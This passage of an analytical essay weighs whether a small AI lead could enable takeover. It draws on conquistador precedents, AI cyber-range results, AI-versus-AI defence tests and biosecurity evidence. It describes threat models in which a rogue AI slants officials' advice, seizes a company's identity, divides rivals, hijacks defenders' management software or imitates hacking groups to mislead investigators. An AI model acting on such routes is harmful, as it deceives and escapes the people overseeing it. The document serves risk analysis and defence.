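| Defeat of all 20 centers | 12% | 65% | Four times in five the attacker beats each center 99% of the time, and otherwise 54% |

In the first example, a perfect defense stops all 500 attempts, so repeating the attack doesn't help. In the second, the centers share a flaw in four cases out of five, and an attacker that can exploit it in one center can exploit it in nearly all. The centers could share a flaw if most governments ran their defenses on the same software or relied on copies of the same AI model.

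Defenders who use different systems are harder to conquer all at once, but they also give an attacker more kinds of defense to probe, and it may be more likely to find one that lets it do serious damage. Anyone who hopes for a balance of power among AI systems is counting on those systems to fail independently. Twenty AI systems trained in similar ways might share a weakness, so a rogue system that gets past one could get past them all.

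### Whether the conquistadors had only a small edge

The best-known argument that a small group with a modest edge can overcome much larger opponents is based on the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used them to argue that an AI system might take over the world without astonishing technology or a large share of global resources. He said he was not a historian and invited corrections.

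Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He gained allies on his way to the capital, took the emperor hostage in his own palace, and then defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. The Aztecs drove him out of the city, inflicting heavy losses. In the final assault in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and 80,000 to 200,000 local soldiers.

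Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a devastating plague. He invited the emperor to a meeting, killed his retinue and took him prisoner. The Spanish then ruled through puppet rulers while they put down revolts, and took about four decades to complete their control.

Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, captured ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents had gunpowder too, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. Neither plague nor civil war explains his success, though he also relied on local allies and had more support from home than Cortés and Pizarro did.

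Kokotajlo concluded that technology was essential but not sufficient. If Cortés had trained 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment and left, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo thought the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience encountering foreign peoples. An AI system would have no experience of taking over the world, but he thought greater intelligence might serve the same purpose.

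Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* described a takeover as a diplomatic process in which the attacker persuades people to obey it. The attacker can start small because each victory brings allies for the next fight. Kokotajlo estimated that local allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. He would have guessed from a list of the conquistadors' assets that they could beat a force ten times their size, but they defeated empires about 10,000 times as large.

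A reader suggested that such conquests might spread like an epidemic. Once the attacker's advantage passes some threshold, how far the attacker gets may depend more on how much there is to conquer than on the size of the advantage. The game with provinces supports this. A side that starts with one province and wins 52.4% of its battles has about a 9% chance of conquering everything, whether there are 60 provinces or 600. Without any edge, its chances would be one in 60 and one in 600.

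But the game assumes that the other provinces never combine against the attacker. The Aztecs' enemies joined Cortés partly because they resented Aztec rule and expected to be better off afterwards. Another reader described the Spanish as one of several powers that local peoples used against each other. Without those divisions, even very good swords could hardly have enabled 500 men to conquer an empire of millions.

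Readers also objected that smallpox had killed people on every side in Mexico and caused chaos. Kokotajlo at first accepted a narrower claim, that such conquests are possible in times of disruption. He withdrew this concession after reading three long history books, but didn't explain in the post what had changed his mind. The Portuguese conquests are his best evidence that a plague isn't necessary, but they are also the weakest example of control. Afonso had the smallest technological edge of the conquerors and took over the least, since he wanted ports and left the surrounding empires in place.

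Even the Spanish had limited control for a long time. They kept local rulers and tax systems, and worked through elites whose languages they didn't speak. According to one reader, the last native revolt in Mexico ended in 1933. Another reader asked why no empire has covered the world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that distance, language and weakening loyalty make large empires harder to hold. The Mongols ruled about 110 million people, roughly twice the usual limit for a premodern empire, and split up within a generation. AI systems might have less trouble with distance, though perhaps not with disloyalty.

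The conquests are good evidence that a small force can beat opponents who are divided and don't understand it. They are weaker evidence that a lead of a few months could beat rivals who have similar systems and are watching closely. The leader would need to divide those rivals, and its success may depend less on its AI than on whether they already distrust each other.

### Taking control from within

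An actor that captures the leadership of a larger organization can use everything the organization controls. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor and began giving orders to the Incas through him before defeating their armies. If one government already controls ten of the 20 centers of power in the earlier example, an attacker that captures that government needs only 11 successes, one for the government and one for each of the other ten centers. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, the attacker's chance of taking all 20 centers rises from 12% to 31%.

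A company could try this with its own government, as Kokotajlo suggested. Officials may come to depend on the company's AI to analyze intelligence, draft laws and run military equipment. The company could then slant the advice they receive, learn of plans to restrain it, and help officials who favor it. A rogue AI could use the same position for its own ends.

An attacker doesn't have to be stronger than all its opponents combined if it can keep them from coordinating. One participant in the 2014 reading group gave the example of the Italian mafia, which ran legitimate businesses, controlled part of the police and disrupted coordination among the rest. He thought an AI system might do something similar, and might also take over a company's identity, including its bank accounts, signatures and brand, wherever software represents the company.

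Capturing a ruler gives control only as long as people keep obeying. Cortés lost control of the Aztec capital when its people rebelled, even though he held the emperor captive. Manco Inca, one of the puppet rulers in Peru, escaped and led a revolt that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. A modern democracy has no single person whose capture would give an attacker control. Courts, legislatures, civil servants and officers can all refuse orders, so the attacker again has to succeed against several centers of power.

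A small lead in capability doesn't help a company much in capturing a government. If its rivals are only weeks behind, a government that becomes suspicious of the company can switch to another supplier with little loss. Officials' trust in the company and the depth of their reliance on its systems matter more. A company with no lead at all might capture a government that depended on it completely. Several equally capable developers protect against this only if officials use each developer's systems to check the others'.

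A state can also capture a company. The Cipher Brief reports an American intelligence assessment that China's centralized system lets the government fold civilian AI firms directly into its military modernization. Even if a company there built the best AI in the world, the state could decide how to use it.

### From an AI lead to victory

An actor with a lead still needs a plan for using it. Andrew Lohn, in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), argues that developing and deploying better AI are only the first steps. The AI must then provide a specific competitive advantage, and the leader needs a theory of victory, which explains how that advantage will achieve the leader's goal despite the opponent's efforts to stop it.

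Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage and asks when AI would make each one decisive, substantial, negligible or counterproductive. He expects some decisive advantages, but not many, because bottlenecks outside AI will limit its effect, opponents will find countermeasures, and one side's superiority may be too small and brief to be decisive. In the contest success function, bottlenecks reduce how much an AI lead adds to *r*, and countermeasures can eliminate the edge before the leader has used it.

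He describes six theories of victory, including dominance, denial and cooperation. Under dominance, the stronger side imposes its will and the weaker side can do little about it. Denial means preventing opponents from achieving their goals, and cooperation means looking for outcomes that benefit everyone. According to CSET, dominance has been the main American approach to AI, though the United States also practices denial by controlling exports and protecting intellectual property.

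Denying a rival control is much easier than gaining it. In the example with 20 independent centers, an attacker with a 90% chance of taking each one fails to take all 20, and so fails to gain control, 88% of the time. Defenders who only want to prevent this succeed in all of those cases, even if the attacker takes 19 centers. A follower may therefore do better to make itself hard to conquer than to race for the lead.

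The essay *'Winning' AI Arms Races* argues that supporters of a race should explain what the United States would do after reaching human-level AI a year or two before China. If the United States just waited while China caught up, it would gain little from being first. An attack, a binding agreement or a permanent economic lead might each make the advantage last, but each would require using that year or two differently.

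Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) calls for a "conversion machine", meaning institutions that can spot breakthroughs and turn them into security capabilities before rivals do. Companies and universities will make most of the discoveries, which will spread quickly, so the government will have only a short time to use them. Aaron Estes, a former American defense and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and is more willing to use them in real work.

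Careful use may also matter more than speed over a longer period. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries will have to live with recurring AI accidents and misuse, and that even a modest advantage in coping with them could compound into a decisive one. By this reasoning, a country that won the race to develop AI could still fall behind one that suffered less damage from it.

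Software attacks avoid most of the delays that slow the adoption of new weapons, and most of the AI advances that now matter for national security are in cybersecurity, according to Foreign Affairs. A lead of a few months is therefore most likely to be useful in cybersecurity before it disappears.

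## What a lead gives an attacker in cyberspace

An attacker with a slightly better model can find software flaws that its target has missed. Those flaws are useful only until the target fixes them, so the value of the lead depends heavily on how quickly defenders work.

### The race over a single flaw

To attack a network, an intruder usually has to find a flaw, build an exploit (a working method of breaking in through the flaw), and spread from the first computer to the ones that matter. The defender tries to find the flaw first, write a patch to fix it, and install the patch on every machine running the faulty software. If an intruder gets in anyway, the defender has to notice, shut the intruder out, and restore the damaged systems.

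AI helps the attacker at every step, because the work is mostly reading code, trying something and checking whether it worked. It helps the defender just as much with finding flaws, and it can also draft patches and watch a network around the clock. It helps much less with installing the patches. A hospital has to test a patch before using it on equipment that patients depend on, and then find a time to switch the equipment off. The makers of some old industrial controllers and medical devices no longer issue patches, so the owners have to replace the equipment, which takes money, factories and technicians.

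Faster discovery can therefore hurt defenders even when they have the same AI as the attacker. Suppose either side needs 90 days to find a flaw without AI and 9 days with it. AI also cuts the attacker's time to build an exploit from 30 days to 3. With or without AI, the defender needs 14 days to write a patch and 60 days to install it everywhere. The 14 days match the average reported for serious flaws in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the other figures are invented.

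| Who has the AI | Attacker ready | Patch installed everywhere | Days open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | Day 120 | Day 164 | 44 |
| Both sides | Day 12 | Day 83 | 71 |
| Only the attacker | Day 12 | Day 164 | 152 |
| Only the defender | Day 120 | Day 83 | 0 |

A lead is valuable because an attacker with sole access to the AI has about twice as long to attack as one whose target has it too. But an attacker with no lead still has 71 days. Even a model that found flaws instantly would shorten that time by only nine days, while cutting the time to install patches from 60 days to 3 would shorten it by 57.

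### How quickly attackers have improved

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models can attack safely. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires the 32-step attack on which GLM-5.2 stalled, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, averaged 22. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

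In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. OpenAI later claimed that its GPT-5.6 Sol had completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts.

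The Last Ones had no active defenders. It gave the models access to the network from the start and did not penalize them for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. With only ten attempts, part of the rise from three successes to six may be luck.

Still, a small improvement in a model can make a large difference to an attack with many steps, because the chances of success at each step multiply, as they do when defeating 20 centers of power. A model with an independent 90% chance at each of 32 steps completes about 3% of its attacks. At 96% it completes 27%, and at 98% it completes 52%. Going from three successes in ten to six requires a rise of only about two percentage points in the chance at each step. Real steps differ in difficulty, but steady progress in skill can still look like a sudden jump in results.

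This may explain part of a disagreement about how fast cyber capability is growing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* says there has been no sudden jump, and notes that researchers forecast the recent gains on a software engineering test fairly accurately a year ahead. Capability may have followed its trend while the number of completed attacks rose sharply.

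More computing power per attempt helps on these ranges too. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on AISI's two ranges. It found that each multiplication of the computing budget added a similar amount of progress, with no sign of leveling off.

### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted route to the goal. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done well on The Last Ones by OpenAI's count, never solved Zero Energy.

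The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

On a task like this, *m* in the contest success function is very large. The weaker model failed every time and the stronger one succeeded every time, even though OpenAI released them only months apart. A lead of one model generation could decide whether an attacker gets into a fixed target at all.

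The test conditions differed from those at a live company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's built-in protections. Automated security software ran on the machines, but neither people nor AI responded to its alerts. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

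OpenAI had already put GPT-6 Astra in its highest category of cyber risk. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model is at the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

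OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on September 1, about seven months after OpenAI first treated a model as High, the level below. In expert-led tests, Astra had found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

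The Critical level describes what a model with the right tools and access can do to hardened systems. A model at that level might still be unable to break into a whole country's networks at once, or to keep control of them once their owners respond.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

In April 2026, a team at the security company Alias Robotics and its partners tested what happens when the target has AI too (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*). They set Claude Opus 4.6 to attack simulated networks and collect planted files called flags, then repeated the attacks with AI agents defending one machine or all of them. The table gives the number of flags the attacker collected in an hour.

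| Defense | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One machine defended | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| Every machine defended | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

This matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a border, where only full coverage stops the attacker. Full coverage could also be cheap, since a single agent with administrator access to all 30 machines protected them for $1.31.

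A weaker model could defend as well as a stronger one in these tests. Alias Robotics' small model, alias2-mini, captured no flags as an attacker. When it defended against Opus 4.6, it protected as many flags as a second copy of Opus 4.6 did. Closing known gaps in a network takes less skill when you already have its layout and passwords than breaking into a network you have never seen.

But on the larger network, the defenders had won by blocking so many connections that every server became unreachable. A bank or hospital couldn't stay unreachable for long. The defenders did worse on a more realistic company network, even with a 30-minute head start. Opus 4.6 as defender cut the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attacker by a factor of three. Alias2-mini noticed the attacker sooner but locked itself out and failed to change the passwords. It lost 11 of 13 machines, as many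 as with no defense.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, ran 20 more contests. The attackers succeeded in all ten on a company network and in none of the ten on a military one, whichever model was defending. In eight of their ten successes, they took over the defender's own management software and used it to control the machines, so a tool that gives the defender complete coverage can also give it to the attacker.

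The military network's design probably accounted for much of the defenders' success. Without opposition, an AI attacker had needed about 48 hours of total work to capture it, compared with 4 hours for the company network, and these contests lasted only about six hours. Balassone and colleagues think more time would have made no difference, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans. A stronger attacker might have found more approaches. The tests show that defenders can hold out against an equal or somewhat stronger attacker, but not that they would hold out against the best attackers of late 2026, because Opus 4.6 is well behind Mythos Preview and both Astra models.

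Real defenses also include products that the tests left out. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) points out that commercial security software now contains AI components that make their own decisions. An agent defending a company has to work with these components without being able to see how they decide.

The software around an attacking model can matter as much as the model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models attack a defended network unaided. Mythos scored 80 and was the only model to break in without a stolen password, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13. Sonnet 5 rivaled Mythos when Booz Allen gave it a harness that connected it to hacking tools and kept it on task. A follower might make up for a worse model with better engineering, and rankings of unaided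 models would not show this. Booz Allen sells a product against AI attacks, so it has an interest in making the threat look widespread.

### The defenders' head start

Defenders have advantages that a test on equal terms leaves out. They own their code, so they can search it without breaking in first. If a developer gives them a strong model before anyone else can use it, they can fix flaws while attackers still depend on weaker tools. The last row of the first table shows this case, where the patch is in place before the attacker is ready.

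Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. Within about a month, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Several of the organizations said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

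Companies could fix their own products fairly quickly. Fixes came much more slowly for open-source software, which many companies use for free and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and by late May had reported 530 high or critical flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 flaws of all severities reported and 97 patched, according to Openwall (2026).

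The count was low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But progress was still slow about five months into the project. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 claimed findings, only about a tenth of which had reached Anthropic's public list. The list showed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a sample as high or critical severity, while the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained that Anthropic released too little detail for outsiders to check its claims.

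Anthropic estimated in May that its scans would turn up nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical flaws. Even by the dashboard's higher figure, volunteers fixed only about 90 flaws a month between late May and early September. At that pace, fixing the rest would take about three more years, even if every flaw fixed so far was high or critical. Better tools and paid help could shorten this a great deal.

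OpenAI reports larger numbers from its own program, Daybreak. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had given thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams special access to its models, and that its code-checking tool had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for high-severity or critical flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the tool scanned over 30,000 codebases between March and June. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had judged about 500,000 more to be fixed. These findings include minor flaws, and OpenAI doesn't say how many were serious. Much of the difference from Glasswing's open-source results is probably because a company that scans its own code can fix it the same day, while an outsider first has to convince the code's maintainers that the flaw is real.

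Governments have tried the same approach on a smaller scale. In two weeks, AISI used frontier models to find and fix several faults in a test copy of its own research platform, including one that let intruders impersonate other users. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI leaves the lab* describes British officials scanning their departments' public code at weekly events. It also warns that a model with a high benchmark score won't necessarily find and fix real flaws.

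This head start ends when attackers get equally good models. AISI describes the four-to-seven-month lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks as the time defenders have to prepare. Counting from Mythos Preview's announcement in April, that time would run out between August and November 2026. That is long enough for a company that can update its products in days, but far too short for volunteers with years of reported flaws to work through, or for a power plant owner who has to replace controllers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also describes the time available to defenders as shrinking.

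Defenders also get this head start only if the leading developer chooses to share. A state that wanted to use its lead against rivals could repair its own systems without disclosing the flaws it found in theirs. A rogue system inside a laboratory would have the newest model before any outside defender did. In both cases, the attacker would get the months of head start that Glasswing gives defenders.

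A secret collection of flaws would lose value as others improved, though. Garrity found 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. If different models tend to find the same flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe thought highly optimized tools might, a follower a few months behind will soon patch many of the flaws that a leader is saving for later.

### RAND's two assessments

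Two RAND publications from 2026 seem to disagree about who benefits. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that attackers have almost always achieved only limited, tactical results, although governments and journalists have long described cyber weapons as strategic, meaning that they could do broad and lasting harm to a country. Attackers couldn't confidently predict the effects of their operations, had to work around complicated secrecy rules, and had too few experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to make strategic attacks significantly more feasible, mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

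Zachary Burdette and colleagues think attackers currently have a structural edge because defenders struggle to work fast enough and on a large enough scale, according to Homeland Security News Wire's account of their RAND report. By easing those problems, AI could make military networks more resilient in the long term, though they add that attackers will always keep some ability to get in.

The two assessments are compatible if attackers gain first and defenders catch up later. The evidence from 2026 supports Sulmeyer on the near term. A $168 run can now do work that would take a team of specialists much longer, while thousands of known flaws remain unfixed. Burdette and colleagues' forecast is harder to test. It is most plausible for an organization that can order all its units to install a patch, and less plausible for a town's water company. It also depends on how quickly armed forces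 replace old equipment, some of which stays in service for decades.

Sulmeyer's other two obstacles are secrecy rules and the difficulty of predicting an attack's effects. Secrecy rules hold back government agencies but would hardly affect a rogue AI system. The difficulty of predicting effects would remain for every attacker. An attacker that only wants to cause harm can accept surprises, but one that wants to take over a country has to know which systems will fail, for how long, and whether its own will fail with them.

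### Disruption or control

Cyberattacks already cause disruption. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days, and The Jakarta Post mentions attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. These victims suffered losses, but none came under the attacker's rule.

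To gain control, an attacker has to hold what it captures while the owners try to take it back. Suppose the attacker needs 15.4 hours to capture a network, the median time GPT-6.2 Astra took on Zero Energy, and the owners need five days to take it back. If the attacker starts again each time it loses a network, it holds each one about 89% of the time. With 20 independent networks, it holds all of them at once only 9% of the time. If the owners need only one day, the attacker still holds about 12 of the 20 on average, which would be a catastrophe for the countries concerned, but it holds all 20 only about 0.005% of the time.

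This example favors the attacker in one way, since real defenders would learn from each attack and make the next one harder. They could also disconnect their most important systems and run them by hand. The NCSC already advises organizations to keep tested backups, prepare to isolate infected systems, and take equipment offline if they can't patch or monitor it.

The example also understates what an attacker could do, because real networks share software. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a security library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. An attacker with several flaws like that could strike many countries at once. But using the flaws would reveal them, and defenders everywhere would start working on the same few patches.

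An attacker might gain time by hiding who it is. Balassone and colleagues told AI attackers to imitate five known hacking groups, four tied to Russia or North Korea and one to China. In the ten successful attacks, 55% to 80% of the techniques matched the official profile of the group being imitated. The researchers conclude that investigators could plausibly mistake the imitation for the real group. A victim that blamed the wrong country might retaliate against it, and rivals who suspected each other would be less likely to unite against the real attacker.

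Even after a successful cyberattack, the attacker would face soldiers, police and officials who could refuse its orders. A cyberattack alone therefore looks capable of severely disrupting a major country, but probably not of controlling it for long. It could give the attacker full control of things that exist only as software, such as a rival's AI model or research records. Stealing or destroying those could lengthen the attacker's lead. Disabling an opponent's radar could also clear the way for an attack with ordinary weapons.

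A small lead in hacking becomes more dangerous as governments automate their armed forces, unless people can switch the machines off without relying on the same network. If software controlled a country's drones, police records and supply systems, an intruder who captured that software would command real force.

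## What a lead gives an attacker in biology

A contagious pathogen spreads without further effort from the attacker, whereas a hacker has to break into one network after another or find a flaw that many of them share. Defenders against a pathogen have to make vaccines, drugs and protective equipment and get them to billions of people. Many writers on AI risk therefore think biology favors attack. If they are right, an attacker with no lead in AI could still do enormous harm, and even a defender with a clear lead might be unable to prevent it.

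### Why biology may favor attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a cure for an engineered pathogen would arrive well after the pathogen, and that the damage would multiply in the meantime. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives two more reasons to expect attackers to have the advantage. Harming a body takes less understanding than repairing it, partly because a medicine has to be safe and a weapon doesn't. An attacker can also choose one threat, while defenders have to prepare for every possible one.

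A better model lets defenders fix software flaws first, but *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that a lead may help them less in biology. Even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for something that a somewhat weaker model helped create. This is a serious problem for the balance-of-power argument, because nineteen well-behaved AI systems might be unable to undo the harm done by a twentieth.

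These are mostly arguments from first principles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites just one study for its suggestion that biology currently favors attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. Nobody seems to have estimated a cost ratio for biology like the one Glaser and Kaufmann proposed for land war. The arguments are about doing damage, which is much easier than taking control.

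### How quickly defenders can respond

Covid-19 provides the best record of how long each stage of a response takes. Governments and health organizations have since adopted the 100 Days Mission. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, describes the mission in *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security* as a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready a little over three months after a global health emergency is declared. The table compares the mission's timeline with what happened in 2020 and 2021.

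| Stage | Covid-19 | 100-day goal |
|---|---|---|
| First known patients to the World Health Organization (WHO) learning of the outbreak | 3 to 4 weeks | Not counted |
| WHO learning of it to declaring an emergency | 30 days | Not counted |
| Declaration to the first authorization of a fully tested vaccine | 307 days | 100 days |
| Authorization to a first dose for half the world's people | About 11 months | No limit set |

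When half the world's people had received a dose, fewer than one in 20 people in low-income countries had.

AI would speed up some of these stages much more than others. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and regulators authorized the first vaccine 326 days after publication. A model that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only those two days. Companies spent most of the remaining time on trials and on preparing factories, which depend on volunteers' immune systems, equipment and regulators. The time it takes to install patches limits cyber defenders for much the same reason.

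Even 100 days is a long time in a fast outbreak. Suppose 100 people have caught a disease at the start of that period, and the number of infections doubles every five days. After 100 days there would be about 105 million. If masks, distancing and isolation slowed the doubling time to 25 days, there would be only 1,600. Detecting the same outbreak 30 days earlier would also cut the number of infections at the start by a factor of 64. A fast vaccine program therefore needs early detection and measures that slow the spread while people wait for the vaccine.

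The 100 Days Mission's fifth yearly report, published in January 2026, found that its target was "not yet achievable in many areas", according to Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026). The secretariat that monitors the mission said outbreaks in 2025 had exposed persistent weaknesses in early detection, coordination and access to treatment. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* found that research funding had declined for most pathogens and that most candidate products were stuck in the first phase of human trials. It identified treatments as a critical gap.

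A four-month lead in AI is slightly longer than 100 days, but defenders could use that time to prepare a vaccine only if they knew which pathogen to expect. Otherwise, they have to rely on measures that work against any pathogen.

### Defenses that work against unknown pathogens

Clean indoor air and masks reduce the spread of airborne diseases in general. They don't have to protect everyone, because an outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. In a hypothetical outbreak where each would normally infect three others, if cleaner air halved that number and masks cut the remainder by 40%, each would infect 0.9 others and the outbreak would die out. With the same measures, an outbreak of a disease twice as contagious would still grow, at 1.8 infections per person.

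This differs from Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a border, where an attacker can win by finding a single gap. An outbreak that starts in a poorly ventilated building may still fade if most other places are well protected. But a country has to install ventilation, buy masks and replace expired stock before an attack, and a lead in AI would not speed up that work much.

Early-warning systems can also work without a list of expected threats. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests checking wastewater for genetic material that is increasing exponentially. It also suggests that AI could scan public data for signs of an outbreak and that people could report infections through a system that protects their privacy. A warning saves time only if officials trust and act on it, so AI may help more with spotting an outbreak than with responding to it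 in the weeks that follow.

Screening tries to stop an attack at an earlier stage. Companies that sell synthetic genetic material can check both orders and customers before shipping. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that do this, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. NTI is an American organization that works on nuclear and biological threats. The government will test the screening systems, and violators can lose their funding. The policy will also require machines that make genetic material inside a laboratory to block any job that an approved system has not cleared.

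The policy takes full effect only in October 2027 and doesn't cover companies, individuals or laboratories that receive no federal money. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to all suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that suppliers elsewhere may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market. Screening is probably most effective against individuals and small groups, since a state can run its own suppliers.

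Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports RAND's warning that no single safeguard can prevent an actor from using AI to try to develop weapons. It also reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such work could gradually make defense cheaper, but much of its pace will depend on laboratories, trials and factories.

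### What still holds attackers back

Successful biological attacks are very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says this is partly because the few people who want to carry out such an attack seldom have the expertise and resources. An attacker has to do delicate physical work, recognize why it has gone wrong and obtain supplies, usually without attracting attention. AI might help an attacker recognize what went wrong, but it can't help as much with the physical work, obtaining supplies or avoiding attention.

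AI helps novices a great deal on computer-based biology tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one test of practical virology questions, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices with AI did much worse than the models alone, so they may not have known what to ask or which answers to trust.

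*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the benefit carried over to a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little experience had eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks related to producing a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

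The trial found no significant benefit, but it was too small to rule one out. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but few participants succeeded. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. When Active Site pooled the results of all the tasks, it estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

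The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants received an equipped laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to find. But they worked alone and could not study outside the sessions, whereas a determined group could take longer and share the work.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by RAND and the non-profit SecureBio, examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This may help explain the result, which many people had put down to novices lacking hands-on skill that no chatbot could teach. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so if bad advice held the novices back in 2025, part of that barrier has already shrunk. No newer randomized laboratory trial seems to have tested how much difference this makes, so the 2025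 result is weak evidence about current models.

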